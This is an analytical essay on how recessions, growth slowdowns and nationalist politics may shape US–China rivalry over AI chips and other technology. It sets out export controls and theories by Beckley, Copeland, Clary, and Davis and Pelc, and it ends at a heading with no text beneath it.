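# How economic crises and nationalist politics shape great-power competition over technology

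## What is to be explained, and why causes are hard to separate

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips that they rent in data centres outside China. President Donald Trump left the same day to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). His party had just done badly in a congressional election, a "blue wave" whose size surprised Republicans, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

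Political scientists and historians have long argued about whether trouble at home makes powerful states more combative abroad. Whether the defeat had anything to do with the rule is one case of that question. For technology, the question is whether recessions and nationalist politics make states compete harder over the inventions they think decisive, which today are above all AI and the chips it runs on.

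### What counts as technological rivalry

Technological rivalry is competition in which states try to gain a technology first, deny it to each other, or end their dependence on each other for it. Competition between two phone makers for customers counts only if their governments step in. Researchers cannot measure a government's hostility directly, so they mostly study policies that leave written records.

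Export controls, the plainest of these, forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. By 2020 the US list of restricted buyers included more than 100 Chinese technology companies, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *What is techno-nationalism and how does it affect trade in technology?* Governments also pay for technology at home. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put $52 billion into the American chip industry. In the earlier contest with Japan, the Defense Department matched the spending of Sematech, a research consortium of US chip makers, with $100 million a year from 1987 to 1996, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019).

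Other measures restrict the movement of money or people. The Biden administration banned US venture capital investment in key Chinese technology sectors, which New America's *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* criticises as part of a wider attempt to slow China down. Albayrak (2022), in *Yeni Tekno-Milliyetçilik ve Çin (2)*, reports that Washington cut the length of visas for Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation from five years to one.

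An export ban is better evidence than a subsidy that a government wants to hold a rival back, because a ban costs its own firms sales. A subsidy can be a jobs programme presented in patriotic terms.

A count of export bans would also miss much of what China does. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) described Beijing demanding technology from foreign firms as a condition of contracts, buying companies abroad, and raising investment in industry at home. Another approach is to measure dependence directly. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matches phrases in Chinese patents to research articles. In the fields that Washington treats as critical, the share of phrases found in Chinese articles rose from 2% in 2000 to 24% in 2025, while the share found in American articles fell from 31% to 18%. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway as Chinese science grew, so it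 is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

### Chips, licences and rented computing

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Most of that work is multiplication, and many of the multiplications can run at the same time. Chips like the H100, from the American company Nvidia, are designed for this, and the processing power they supply is usually called compute. Older chips can do the same calculations, but a developer then needs more chips, electricity and time. A state that controls the best chips can therefore slow a rival's AI development but not stop it.

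Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's machines come largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. American factories once had nearly 40% of the world's chip manufacturing and now have about 12%, by the Hinrich Foundation's figures. Washington can still restrict who buys chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American software or technology. In 2020 this rule cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei had to stop producing its best phone chips.

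An export licence is a government's permission for a sale that its rules otherwise forbid. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for chips. China's Ministry of Commerce issues them for goods whose export China restricts, such as certain rare-earth metals.

Controls of this kind were developed for goods that cross borders, so they left a gap for remote access. A company can rent the use of chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman,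 told the House that "physical export controls" did not cover such arrangements.

The November rule is meant to close the gap by counting computing power. US regulators rate a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals about 750 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time.

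Politics can also influence licensing decisions. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the new rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. An administration can tighten or relax its policy without changing the rule's text, through which applications it approves or leaves pending.

### Hard times and national feeling

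An economic crisis is a recession, a financial crash or a depression. Output falls, firms fail and people lose their jobs, often within months. A growth slowdown is a lasting fall in a country's growth rate, which need not involve a recession. An economy that grows 10% a year doubles in about seven years, but at 5% it takes about fourteen. Even if nobody loses a job, a government that was counting on overtaking a rival by a certain date has to revise its forecast. The United States had a crisis in 2008, while China has mostly had a slowdown since about 2010. If both countries then turn more combative, they may do so for largely different reasons.

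Nationalist politics means appeals that put the nation's standing or independence first and present another state as a threat to it. Leaders may be responding to feelings the public already has, or they may stir up those feelings because they are useful, and these two cases also need to be distinguished.

The American panic over China's "social credit" system shows how hard it is to tell whether politicians respond to public fears or help create them. In 2018 Vice President Mike Pence called the system Orwellian, and Governor Ron DeSantis later signed a law banning social credit scores in Florida. New America points out that specialists in Chinese law had dismissed the frightening reports as mischaracterisations, since the system mainly dealt with businesses and rarely touched ordinary citizens. Floridians may have worried about such scores before any politician mentioned them, or they may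 have picked up the worry from politicians and the press, and the wording of the law would be the same in both cases.

### Techno-nationalism

Techno-nationalism is the belief that a nation's security and standing depend on its own control of key technologies. Albayrak traces the term to a 1987 *Atlantic Monthly* article by Robert Reich, an American writer on political economy, published when Americans saw Japan as a serious economic threat. The term spread after the political scientist Richard Samuels used it in a 1994 book to translate *gijutsu rikkoku*, a Japanese slogan about building the nation through technology.

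Western analysts have mostly applied the word "techno-nationalism" to Japan and, later, China. In *Nations*, the historian Edgerton (2008) considers this a great mistake, because intellectuals in nearly every country were nationalistic about science and technology in the mid-twentieth century. The British, for instance, grew up thinking of radar, the jet engine and television as their own inventions.

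Some scholars use "techno-nationalism" to mean policies instead of a belief. Li, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Techno-nationalism and cross-border acquisitions in an age of geopolitical rivalry*, define its geopolitical form as the use of technology policies to gain or keep an advantage over other states. This definition suits a study of company takeovers but not a study of causes, because if the word already covers export controls, then "techno-nationalism leads to export controls" is true by definition and explains nothing. Edgerton (2007), in *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, treats it as an ideology, separate from policies and from reality. One can ask whether techno-nationalism changes what governments do only if the word is used in this sense.

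Edgerton doubts much of this belief. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research and development. The Soviet Union spent 2.9% of its national product on research in the late 1960s, the same share as the United States, but has a reputation for contributing almost nothing new to modern industry. Countries get more of their new technology from abroad than they invent themselves.

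This seems right about growth when technology moves fairly freely. It is less reassuring to a country whose supplier can refuse to sell, as happened to Huawei. Each new export control gives the targeted state a better reason to want its own chips, so techno-nationalism in one country can make it more sensible in another.

### Three routes from home to abroad

Suppose a recession does hit, or a wave of nationalist feeling. How would it reach technology policy?

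An economic crisis could shape technology competition through voters and firms that want protection. People who lose work to foreign competitors ask their government for help, which may come as tariffs, subsidies or restrictions on those competitors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the American chip industry in the 1980s this way. The industry was losing ground and shedding jobs, and in 1983 its trade association accused Japan of unfair practices. A trade agreement followed in 1986. A Pentagon advisory board published a military case for protecting the industry only in February 1987, two months before Washington imposed sanctions. This order of events suggests that commercial distress came first and the security argument later, although Cato opposes protection and so has a reason to present the history this way. Firms can also oppose restrictions, since a company that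 earns money in the rival's market would lose revenue under a ban.

Leaders' own interests can also affect how they treat a rival. A president in difficulty may win support by standing up to a foreign power, and according to diversionary theory, leaders in trouble at home pick disputes abroad for this purpose. But confrontation can also hurt a leader if it raises prices or wrecks a deal. Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reported. A fragile trade truce was in force at the time.

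A weaker economy also brings in less tax and leaves more people in need of support, so a government has less to spend on a technological contest. This should affect subsidies and research programmes most. Export controls cost the treasury almost nothing because companies bear the loss, so a recession could shift a government from building its own technology toward denying technology to others.

The effects of a recession can cancel out. If angry voters push a government toward confrontation while a shortage of money restrains it, a researcher may find no link between recessions and rivalry, even though both pressures affected the government's choices.

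### Why a sequence proves little

The November rule followed an election defeat, but it also followed several other developments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. News reports had accused the Commerce Department of failing to stop chip smuggling. The Korea Times also notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before he meets Chinese leaders, and that the department had promised since early 2025 to replace an older chip rule. The rule might well have come out on the same day without the election.

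Larger episodes have the same problem. In 2008 Russia invaded Georgia and the American financial system nearly collapsed. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, count both among the events that shook cooperation between the great powers, and argue that China learned from the financial crisis that it needed an alternative to American dominance. We cannot tell from that one year how much of the later rivalry came from the crash, and how much from the war or China's growing strength.

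Looking further back in history is of only limited help in separating these causes. The best-known collection of cases, by the political scientist Graham Allison, has 16 contests between a rising and an established power since the late 1400s, 12 of which ended in war. Sorting them by whether there was a depression and whether nationalists were in charge leaves an average of only four cases in each of the four groups. The cases are also classified by whether they led to war, which is a poor guide to conflict over technology.

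Causation may also run the other way, since tariffs and export bans can damage an economy and make people angrier at the rival country. Or a single development may cause all of these. When a foreign power rises quickly, its factories take jobs and its military prospects worry generals. Lost jobs, nationalism and export controls would then appear together even if the first two had no effect on the third.

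Comparing cases in which one suspected cause is present and another is missing would help separate them. The American measures against China from 2017 to 2019 are useful for this because the US economy was growing throughout. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) dates the investigation of China's technology practices to August 2017, the first tariffs to January 2018, a new export control law to later that year, and Huawei's addition to the restricted list to May 2019. Rivalry can therefore sharpen without a recession, though this does not rule out nationalism or the slower effects of the 2008 financial crisis as causes.

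The American contest with Japan lacked a different possible cause, military rivalry, because Japan was an ally under US military protection. Even so, alarm at Japan's rise led the US government, academics and industry groups to publish dozens of lists of critical technologies in the 1980s and 1990s (*The Logic of Strategic Assets*, 2020). Congress ordered another such list in the CHIPS and Science Act, with China in mind. But Schoff and Mori (2020), in *The U.S.-Japan Alliance in an Age of Resurgent Techno-Nationalism*, call the contest with Japan relatively short-lived and expect the one with China to be longer and more intense. Factors common to both contests cannot by themselves explain that difference.

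Election dates offer another test. They are fixed in the United States, so a recession or a foreign scare cannot bring a vote forward. If controls on a rival regularly tightened as elections approached, in good years and bad, that would be decent evidence that domestic politics was partly responsible.

Researchers who have studied such comparisons fall roughly into three groups. Some think economic crisis and nationalism intensify rivalry between great powers. Others think hard times restrain it, because governments in economic trouble cannot afford a contest or do not want one. The rest think rivalry depends on the balance of power and the value of the technology, whatever happens at home.

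## The view that crisis and nationalism intensify rivalry

People who think trouble at home makes states more combative disagree about which fear is responsible. Some blame a leader's fear of losing office, some a government's fear that its country's rise is ending, and some a government's fear that foreigners will stop selling it essential goods. Scholars developed all of these arguments to explain wars, and some apply better than others to competition over chips.

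### Leaders who gain from a quarrel

Diversionary theory starts from the rally effect, the jump in a leader's approval that often follows the start of an international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller described the effect in 1970. He thought that to produce a rally, an event had to be international, involve the president directly, and be dramatic and sharply focused. George H. W. Bush's approval reached 89% in Gallup polling at the end of the 1991 Gulf War, but the rally faded, and he lost his re-election the next year, with voters unhappy about the economy.

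A leader who is likely to lose office anyway may risk a war even for a brief benefit. Suppose a president has a 20% chance of keeping office if nothing changes. A foreign confrontation has a 30% chance of succeeding, which would save her, and a 70% chance of failing, which would remove her from office. The confrontation improves her odds, but a president with a 60% chance of re-election would refuse it. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". It can be terrible for the country, which suffers the full harm of a failed war, while the leader risks a job she would probably have lost. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis, lost to Britain within eleven weeks and gave up power the following year.

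The theory applies only when several conditions hold at once. The leader must be in real danger but still able to recover. There must be a foreign state that the public already distrusts, or the quarrel will look like a stunt, and this is where nationalism matters most. That state must also be willing to quarrel, and its government may choose to keep quiet for a few months if it sees that a rival leader is in trouble. Finally, the leader must lack an easier remedy, such as a tax cut.

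Leaders who face no elections still worry about losing power. The Bulwark's *China Could Be More Aggressive Post-Growth* argues that the Chinese Communist Party may turn to expansion to justify its rule once it can no longer raise living standards. But China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* observes that Xi Jinping stokes nationalism in a way that focuses public attention on the future and reduces scrutiny of the present. If speeches can do that, a party that controls the press may not need a confrontation with the United States, which would be a riskier way to get the same result.

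Diversionary theory, which holds that leaders in trouble at home start disputes abroad, fits technology policy poorly. Few voters will rally behind a technical rule such as a licence threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Chip controls also carry little political risk, because no soldiers die and nobody can tell before the next election whether the controls worked, so a leader doesn't have to be desperate to try them. If leaders do use technology for diversion, they should mostly choose low-risk, visible measures against companies that voters have heard of, such as Huawei, and leave the more technical controls to officials. Even for military conflict, statistical tests of the theory have given mixed results.

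### Beckley's peaking powers

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, makes an argument that applies even if the leader is popular. *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley 2023) defines a peaking power as a country whose economic ascent has slowed but not yet stopped. Beckley considers such countries more dangerous than rising or declining ones. A rising power can wait because it will be stronger in ten years, and a declining power often has to cut its commitments to stay solvent. A peaking power has the army and industry that its boom paid for, and its leaders think they have only a limited time to use them.

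The boom also makes the slowdown harder to bear, because it raised citizens' expectations and alarmed neighbouring states. Leaders could try to restore growth through reform, but reform is slow and tends to take money from the people who keep the regime in power. Beckley thinks they usually choose mercantilist expansion instead, his term for suppressing dissent, protecting the home market, and using state power to secure customers and raw materials abroad, with a navy to guard the routes.

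Beckley's main study, *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), appeared in *International Security* and covers the past 150 years. An earlier version, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, explains how he chose the cases. Nearly a dozen great powers met his two criteria, which were that the economy grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more and that its average growth rate then fell by at least half over the following decade. Beckley examined what each government did at home and abroad after the slowdown. As possible explanations for how violent each response became, he considered how open foreign markets were and how far the state owned or directed the economy. He reports that none of these powers quietly accepted slower growth.

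The main examples from Beckley's two accounts are these:

| Power and period | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | Suppressed strikes; set the highest tariffs in the world | Built a large navy; fought Spain; took the Philippines and Puerto Rico |
| Russia, around 1900 | Centralised power in the Tsar; some 70% of the empire under martial law by 1905 | Occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria with 170,000 troops |
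| Germany and Japan between the world wars | Turned to authoritarian rule | Conquered neighbours for land and resources |
| France from the 1970s | No domestic crackdown listed | Kept 14,000 troops in former African colonies; intervened a dozen times in two decades |
| Japan from the 1970s | Lent heavily to struggling firms | Quintupled foreign investment; patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles out |
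| Russia after 2009 | Jailed dissidents; banned foreign NGOs | Pressed neighbours to join its trade bloc; annexed Crimea |

Japan is the most useful case because it faced closed markets in the 1930s and fairly open ones in the 1970s. It went to war for resources in the first period and mostly invested and traded in the second. Beckley finds that all five state-dominated economies that slowed down while foreign markets were closing resorted to military coercion or conquest. They were Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. He argues that the government and big firms in such countries depend on each other, so the government protects the firms when profits dry up, and it can shift the burden to ordinary people through taxes, higher prices and conscription.

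Beckley counts China as a high-risk case because it has a state-led economy and faces rising protectionism. By his account, China's growth rate fell by more than half during the 2010s while its debt rose by $29 trillion. Over the same period, Beijing tripled its investment abroad, quintupled its overseas lending, rapidly built warships and rammed other countries' vessels in disputed waters. Beckley also examined Chinese government documents, statements by the elite, and assessments of China's foreign contracts and military spending. He concludes that economic trouble at least partly caused the expansion.

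In technology, he is most worried about what the Party calls "chokepoints", goods and services that other countries cannot do without. If China controlled enough of them, it could force concessions from its customers. Slow growth also gives China a more ordinary reason to compete. *Peak China* (Agee, 2025) describes a country trying to grow through innovation and consumption instead of cheap labour and debt-funded building. A government in that position wants advanced chips for its economy even if it has no plans for conquest.

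Beckley's theory does not easily explain rivalry over technology. In *Desperate Times*, he lists investment in education and research among the reforms that slowing powers could choose instead of expansion, and says that leaders usually avoid such reforms because they are costly and take years to produce results. China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on research, so by his classification much of its technology drive counts as a peaceful alternative to expansion. A leader who believes time is short should prefer a quick gain, such as seizing territory, to a chip industry that may take decades to build. Chinese spending on chips looks more like the behaviour of a government that expects to survive and be stronger in twenty years.

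The theory also applies to only one side. It might explain why China wants to end its dependence on American technology, but it doesn't explain why the United States imposed the chip controls, because the United States is not the peaking power in Beckley's account of the present contest.

### How much the cases prove

Beckley chose his countries because their growth had slowed, so his study can show what slowing powers do but not that they behave worse than powers that keep growing. Fast-growing states have also conquered a lot of territory. The United States took California and much of the Southwest from Mexico in the 1840s, long before the slowdown in Beckley's study. In an April 2026 interview with Tufts Now, his university's magazine, Beckley himself cites Britain's Opium Wars against China as an example of what rising powers did, and says that the era of rising powers led to two world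 wars and the Cold War. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that peaking powers are the most dangerous kind.

Comparing the same country before and after its slowdown provides better evidence. Russia relied on trade and investment in the Far East until its growth faltered, and then sent troops. China loosened political controls and tried to reassure its neighbours during the boom of the 1990s and early 2000s, but became much more combative in the 2010s. By then, however, China was also far stronger. A letter to the editors of *International Security*, in a selection from ChinaMed (2026), a research project on China, points out that Beijing's tolerance of risk rose as its capabilities grew. Economic anxiety and growing strength would both have produced more ships in the South China Sea, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

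The study also has fewer independent cases than it seems to, because three of the five violent state-dominated economies are Russia under different governments. Whatever makes Russia expand, whether geography or its political traditions, could explain all three regardless of growth rates. The study defines "expansion" broadly enough to include both the occupation of Manchuria and Japanese companies buying foreign real estate. Nearly every large economy invests abroad when returns at home fall, so the finding that every peaking power expanded is less striking than it appears. The finding about violence is narrower and more interesting, but it rests on those five cases.

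Critics have also disputed the historical evidence. Beckley and the historian Hal Brands made a broader version of the argument in their 2022 book *Danger Zone*, with Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as the leading examples. In his review for Responsible Statecraft, *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022), Andrew Latham complains that the book picks the most convenient explanation of each war from among many, some of which have little to do with fear of decline. By his summary, the book describes Germany as losing ground demographically and Japan as losing ground strategically. An earlier Foreign Policy article by Brands and Beckley, *China Is a Declining Power*, adds ancient Athens, which feared an adverse shift in naval power. These examples raise another difficulty, because all three states feared falling behind, which can happen to a country whose economy is growing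 well.

China may not qualify as a peaking power under the rule in *Desperate Times*, which requires growth to fall by half. By official figures, its economy grew about 10% a year in the 2000s and between 7% and 8% in the 2010s, a fall of roughly a quarter. Beckley gets a bigger drop by comparing single years, from 15% in 2007 to 6% in 2019. He also makes the fair point that many economists believe the true rate in 2019 was about half the official one. If they are right, China comes much closer to meeting the rule. Ian Bremmer, who has debated Beckley on the question, is skeptical of the general claim. He notes in GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* that predictions of China's peak or collapse have appeared every few years for decades and have so far been wrong.

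The theory depends on China's leaders believing that time is running out, so their beliefs matter more here than the true growth rate. China Leadership Monitor finds no public evidence that they believe this. Xi told American executives in March 2024 that China would not peak, and even in private, Chinese officials and experts tend to describe the United States as the country in relative decline. Beckley points to internal speeches in which Xi warned Party members of a Soviet-style collapse. Xi's public assurance and his internal warnings are both weak evidence, because no leader would announce that his country's best days were over, and warnings of collapse are a traditional way to enforce discipline in a communist party. The private remarks by officials and experts are probably the best evidence available, and they count somewhat against Beckley.

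Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, draws the opposite conclusion from the same slowdown. In *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, Drezner quotes his argument that a China no longer overtaking the United States has less reason to fight it, and that a trade war lets the two countries hurt each other without violence. Drezner thinks both conclusions can be right, because a slowdown may remove one cause of war and add another. If Gartzke is right that economic weapons can substitute for military ones, chip controls could multiply while the danger of war falls. Evidence about wars would then be a poor guide to technological rivalry, and might even suggest the opposite trend.

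Beckley has since widened his argument. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay in autumn 2025, he argued that the age of rising powers is over because populations are ageing, debts are large and established powers make it harder for newcomers to catch up. He concedes in the Tufts interview that older and more indebted societies may be less willing to support military adventures, and gives Japan and Germany today as examples. The concession is considerable because, by his own account, China is ageing fast and has debts of more than three times its yearly output. But he still holds that slowing powers "don't mellow out", and says they tend to put more money into strategic industries as well as the military. An ageing country can subsidise chip factories without going to war, so the concession weakens his forecast about Taiwan more than his forecast about technology.

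He also applies part of the argument to the United States, where he thinks slow growth partly explains polarisation because it has made politics more of a fight over fixed shares. This is closer to a theory of domestic conflict, and he does not show that such conflict led to any particular measure against China.

### The fear of being cut off

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, developed his trade expectations theory to settle an old argument about whether trade prevents war. Liberals say it does, because trading partners have a lot to lose by fighting. Realists, who think states care above all about security, reply that a country that depends on foreign oil or food is vulnerable and may fight to secure its supply. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that dependence keeps a state peaceful while it expects trade to continue, but makes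 it aggressive when it expects to be cut off.

A little arithmetic shows why. Say that trade is worth *B* to a country while it lasts, that a cut-off would cost it *C*, and that it puts the probability of continued trade at *p*. The expected value of relying on trade is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Let *B* be 10 and *C* be 30. At a 90% chance of continued trade, the expected value is 9 − 3, or 6. At 60% it is 6 − 12, or −6. The country is still trading as before, but it now expects to lose from its dependence, and its government will start to consider alternatives that had seemed worse, including the use of force. For a country that could easily find another supplier, with a *C* of only 5, the expected value at 60% would still be 6 − 2, or 4. The same threat is therefore more dangerous when the target depends heavily on the goods.

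In this theory a crisis in one country can produce hostility in another. A depression or a nationalist election victory leads a government to raise tariffs or restrict exports. Its trading partners may not be in trouble, but they have to revise their estimate of *p*. They arm or look for supplies they can control, which alarms the first country, and it restricts trade further. Copeland's readers usually think first of Japan before 1941. Beckley relies on Copeland's book for his account of Germany and Japan between the wars, so those cases do not give the two theories independent support.

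Computer chips seem to illustrate this argument well. According to *Desperate Times*, China imported about 80% of its chips and 90% of its advanced manufacturing equipment at the start of the 2020s. An American official may see an export control as a precaution to keep the best chips out of Chinese weapons, while officials in Beijing see it as evidence of what Washington will withhold next. The Chinese government then has more reason to build its own industry and to look for American dependencies that it can exploit in return, such as rare earths. Washington can take both responses as proof that the control was justified.

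War is a less natural response to a chip embargo than to an oil embargo. An army can pump oil from a field it captures, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan need foreign parts, software and engineers. An army that captured them would probably get none of these, so self-reliance is a much better answer than conquest. Copeland's theory may therefore explain technological rivalry, including attempts to end dependence, better than it explains the danger of a war over chips.

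It is safer to say that American controls sped up China's drive for self-reliance than that they created it. Beijing announced its "Made in China 2025" plan for advanced industries in 2015, before the tariffs and well before the main chip controls. Copeland could answer that China already had reason to doubt its suppliers. But if any early drive for independence counts as a response to expected restrictions, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the theory.

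Copeland's and Beckley's arguments lead to different advice about AI. In *Desperate Times* Beckley recommended that the United States and its allies extend their export restrictions to AI chips, but warned against a full technological embargo. In October 2023 he praised targeted controls on advanced semiconductors but admitted that mishandled American policy could choke China economically and provoke it. He is therefore recommending a limited form of something he thinks makes peaking powers violent, since his risk factors include closing markets. His recommendation is defensible if Beijing can distinguish limited controls from the start of a full embargo.

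Some evidence suggests that it cannot, or at least prefers not to. In March 2023, five months after Washington's first broad controls on AI chips, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-around containment, encirclement, and suppression". He may have been exaggerating for a domestic audience, but Copeland's argument depends on whether Chinese planners now expect further restrictions. A promise from Washington to stop at chips would not reassure them much, since any later administration could break it.

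## The view that hard times restrain rivals, depending on who governs

Rivalry is expensive because a government must station troops on the border, match the other side's weapons and give up trade. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, argues that an economic crisis draws leaders' attention to these costs and gives them a reason to make peace. His argument applies only if the leader can overrule the people at home who want the rivalry to continue. Beckley reached the opposite conclusion, though he studied long slowdowns rather than crises.

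### The price of a rivalry

*The politics of peace* (Clary 2015) argues that leaders normally maintain their country's basic strategy until a crisis forces them to revise it. A government that has run out of foreign currency needs loans and lower military spending, and peace with a rival can help with both. It may also need trade. *Rivalries war and trade* finds that accounting for strategic rivalries reduces the estimated effect of wars on trade by nearly 35%, which suggests that hostility causes some of the trade loss that economists attribute to fighting.

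Leaders who want to ease a rivalry can be blocked by veto players, the people or bodies inside a government whose consent is needed to change policy. A review of Clary's 2022 book, *The Difficult Politics of Peace*, explains that veto players tend to keep a rivalry going because continuing a policy requires fewer people's agreement than replacing it, and because weak leaders fear that hawks will stall, sabotage the talks or feed them distorted information. Participants in a Carnegie Endowment event (2021) argued similarly that moderates can't conciliate a rival until they have overcome hardliners at home. They thought economic stagnation could encourage peace, but so could a growing military threat from the rival.

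Clary tested the theory on more than 100 strategic rivalries since the Second World War, 67 of which had ended. He found that a rivalry was more than three times as likely to end when the leader had both an economic reason to make peace and the power to do so. Even under these favourable conditions, most rivalries would survive any given year. Suppose, for illustration, that a rivalry has a 2% chance of ending each year in unfavourable conditions and a 6% chance in favourable ones. After ten years, about 18% of rivalries in unfavourable conditions would have ended, compared with 46% of those in favourable conditions.

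The result doesn't isolate the effect of a crisis, because Clary's favourable conditions combine economic need with political control. Perhaps leaders with firm control make peace more often in good times as well. Also, most of the 67 rivalries were between smaller states, which can save a large part of their budget by making peace, whereas a superpower has more money to draw on.

Other shocks seem to have the opposite effect. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* that disasters are more likely to increase conflict between rivals than to bring peace. An earthquake differs from a recession in many ways, but both leave a government short of money. If that shortage alone made leaders conciliatory, disasters should make them conciliatory too.

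### Pakistan's two attempts

In *The Difficult Politics of Peace and the India-Pakistan Rivalry*, Clary (2014) finds that economic downturns repeatedly led India and Pakistan to attempt reconciliation. Each time, veto players sabotaged the attempt or leaders abandoned it because they feared hardliners at home.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the sanctions that followed pushed Pakistan, already short of foreign currency, close to default. In February 1999 its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, received his Indian counterpart, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, in Lahore, where they signed a declaration promising to reduce the risk of war. But Pakistani soldiers were already crossing the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. The two armies fought there until July, and in October Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew Sharif. How much Sharif knew about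 the operation is still disputed, but he did not control the army, which could ruin his policy without needing a formal vote.

Musharraf then made peace overtures himself. By 2003 he was both president and army chief, so Pakistan's main veto player was now its leader. He and Vajpayee opened a dialogue early that year, and a ceasefire in Kashmir followed in November. Lawfare's *India-Pakistan* attributes the ceasefire to leaders with a strong grip on foreign policy, as Clary's theory would predict.

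The comparison is useful because the country and the rival stayed the same while control of the government changed, but it supports only half the theory. Pakistan's economy was recovering by 2003, helped by American aid and debt relief, so economic need was weaker than in 1999, when peace failed. The two countries had also come close to war in 2002, which gave both leaders a non-economic reason to step back. And firm control only lets a leader do what he wants, which may be to pursue confrontation.

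Xi Jinping faces few people who could block a settlement, while an American president has to deal with Congress, which can write restrictions into law. If Clary is right, a severe economic crisis in China should make Beijing more willing to compromise, but the same crisis in the United States might lead the president to offer a compromise that Congress then blocks.

### Fear of retaliation

Governments can show restraint even when their leaders are not friends. In *Cooperation in Hard Times*, Davis and Pelc (2017) ask why governments raised so few trade barriers after the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that a government in economic trouble wants to protect its industries but hesitates when its trading partners are in trouble too. Those partners are already close to imposing barriers of their own, so one new duty could set off a trade war when every country needs its exports.

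Davis and Pelc examined trade remedies, the extra duties that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow when imports injure a domestic industry. Governments don't have to use them, so a government that holds back is doing more than the law requires. The main data cover imports by product for 29 economies from 1996 to 2011, with the European Union counted as one. Davis and Pelc scored each country from 0 to 6 each year by counting how many of six kinds of crisis it had, including banking crises, currency crises and defaults. Indonesia scored 6 in 1998. They then calculated an average score for the rest of the world, giving larger economies more weight.

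One of their models is simple enough to work through. If *D* is the crisis score at home and *R* is the weighted score abroad, the change in the probability that a government opens an investigation into a product is about

0.022*D* + 0.965*R* − 0.403*DR*.

For a country in a very severe crisis (*D* = 5), the probability of an investigation rises by 11 percentage points if the rest of the world is healthy, by about 6 points if *R* is 0.05, and by only half a point if *R* is 0.10. These figures apply to products that had faced an investigation at some point in the period, and the estimates are least certain at the extremes. Using a wider set of products, Davis and Pelc found that a typical increase in trouble abroad cut the probability of an investigation by 40% for a country with a score of 5.

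By the same formula, trouble abroad reduces protection only in countries whose own score is above about 2.4. Davis and Pelc gave the United States a score of 2 for 2008, but their estimates for whole countries instead of single products put the threshold between 1 and 2, so it's unclear whether the American government of 2008 was in the restrained group. Protection also rose when many countries had banking crises at once, an exception that Davis and Pelc don't explain. The overall finding is fairly solid, since it also holds for tariff increases, for the years before 2008, and without the United States and the European Union.

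Davis and Pelc think that governments learned restraint partly from the Smoot–Hawley Act, the American tariff of 1930, which led other countries to retaliate and which many people blame for deepening the Depression. Mentions of the act in Congress peaked in 1997 and 2009, when crises were widespread, but did not rise during the American recession of 2001. Pascal Lamy, who led the WTO in 2008, kept a photograph of the tariff's two sponsors in his office. Davis and Pelc claim only that the story makes politicians expect retaliation, whether or not they have the history right. They acknowledge that they could not measure this informal coordination directly. The speeches in Congress show what politicians were talking about but don't prove that the tariff's history changed their votes.

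For a healthy country, where *D* is zero, the formula predicts more protection as trouble abroad grows, because firms in struggling countries send their unsold goods to customers who can still pay. The United States has made roughly this complaint about cheap Chinese exports in recent years, although China has had a slowdown rather than the kind of crisis Davis and Pelc measured. A rival's economic trouble can therefore make the other side more hostile even if it makes the rival more cautious.

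### Supporters who live from trade

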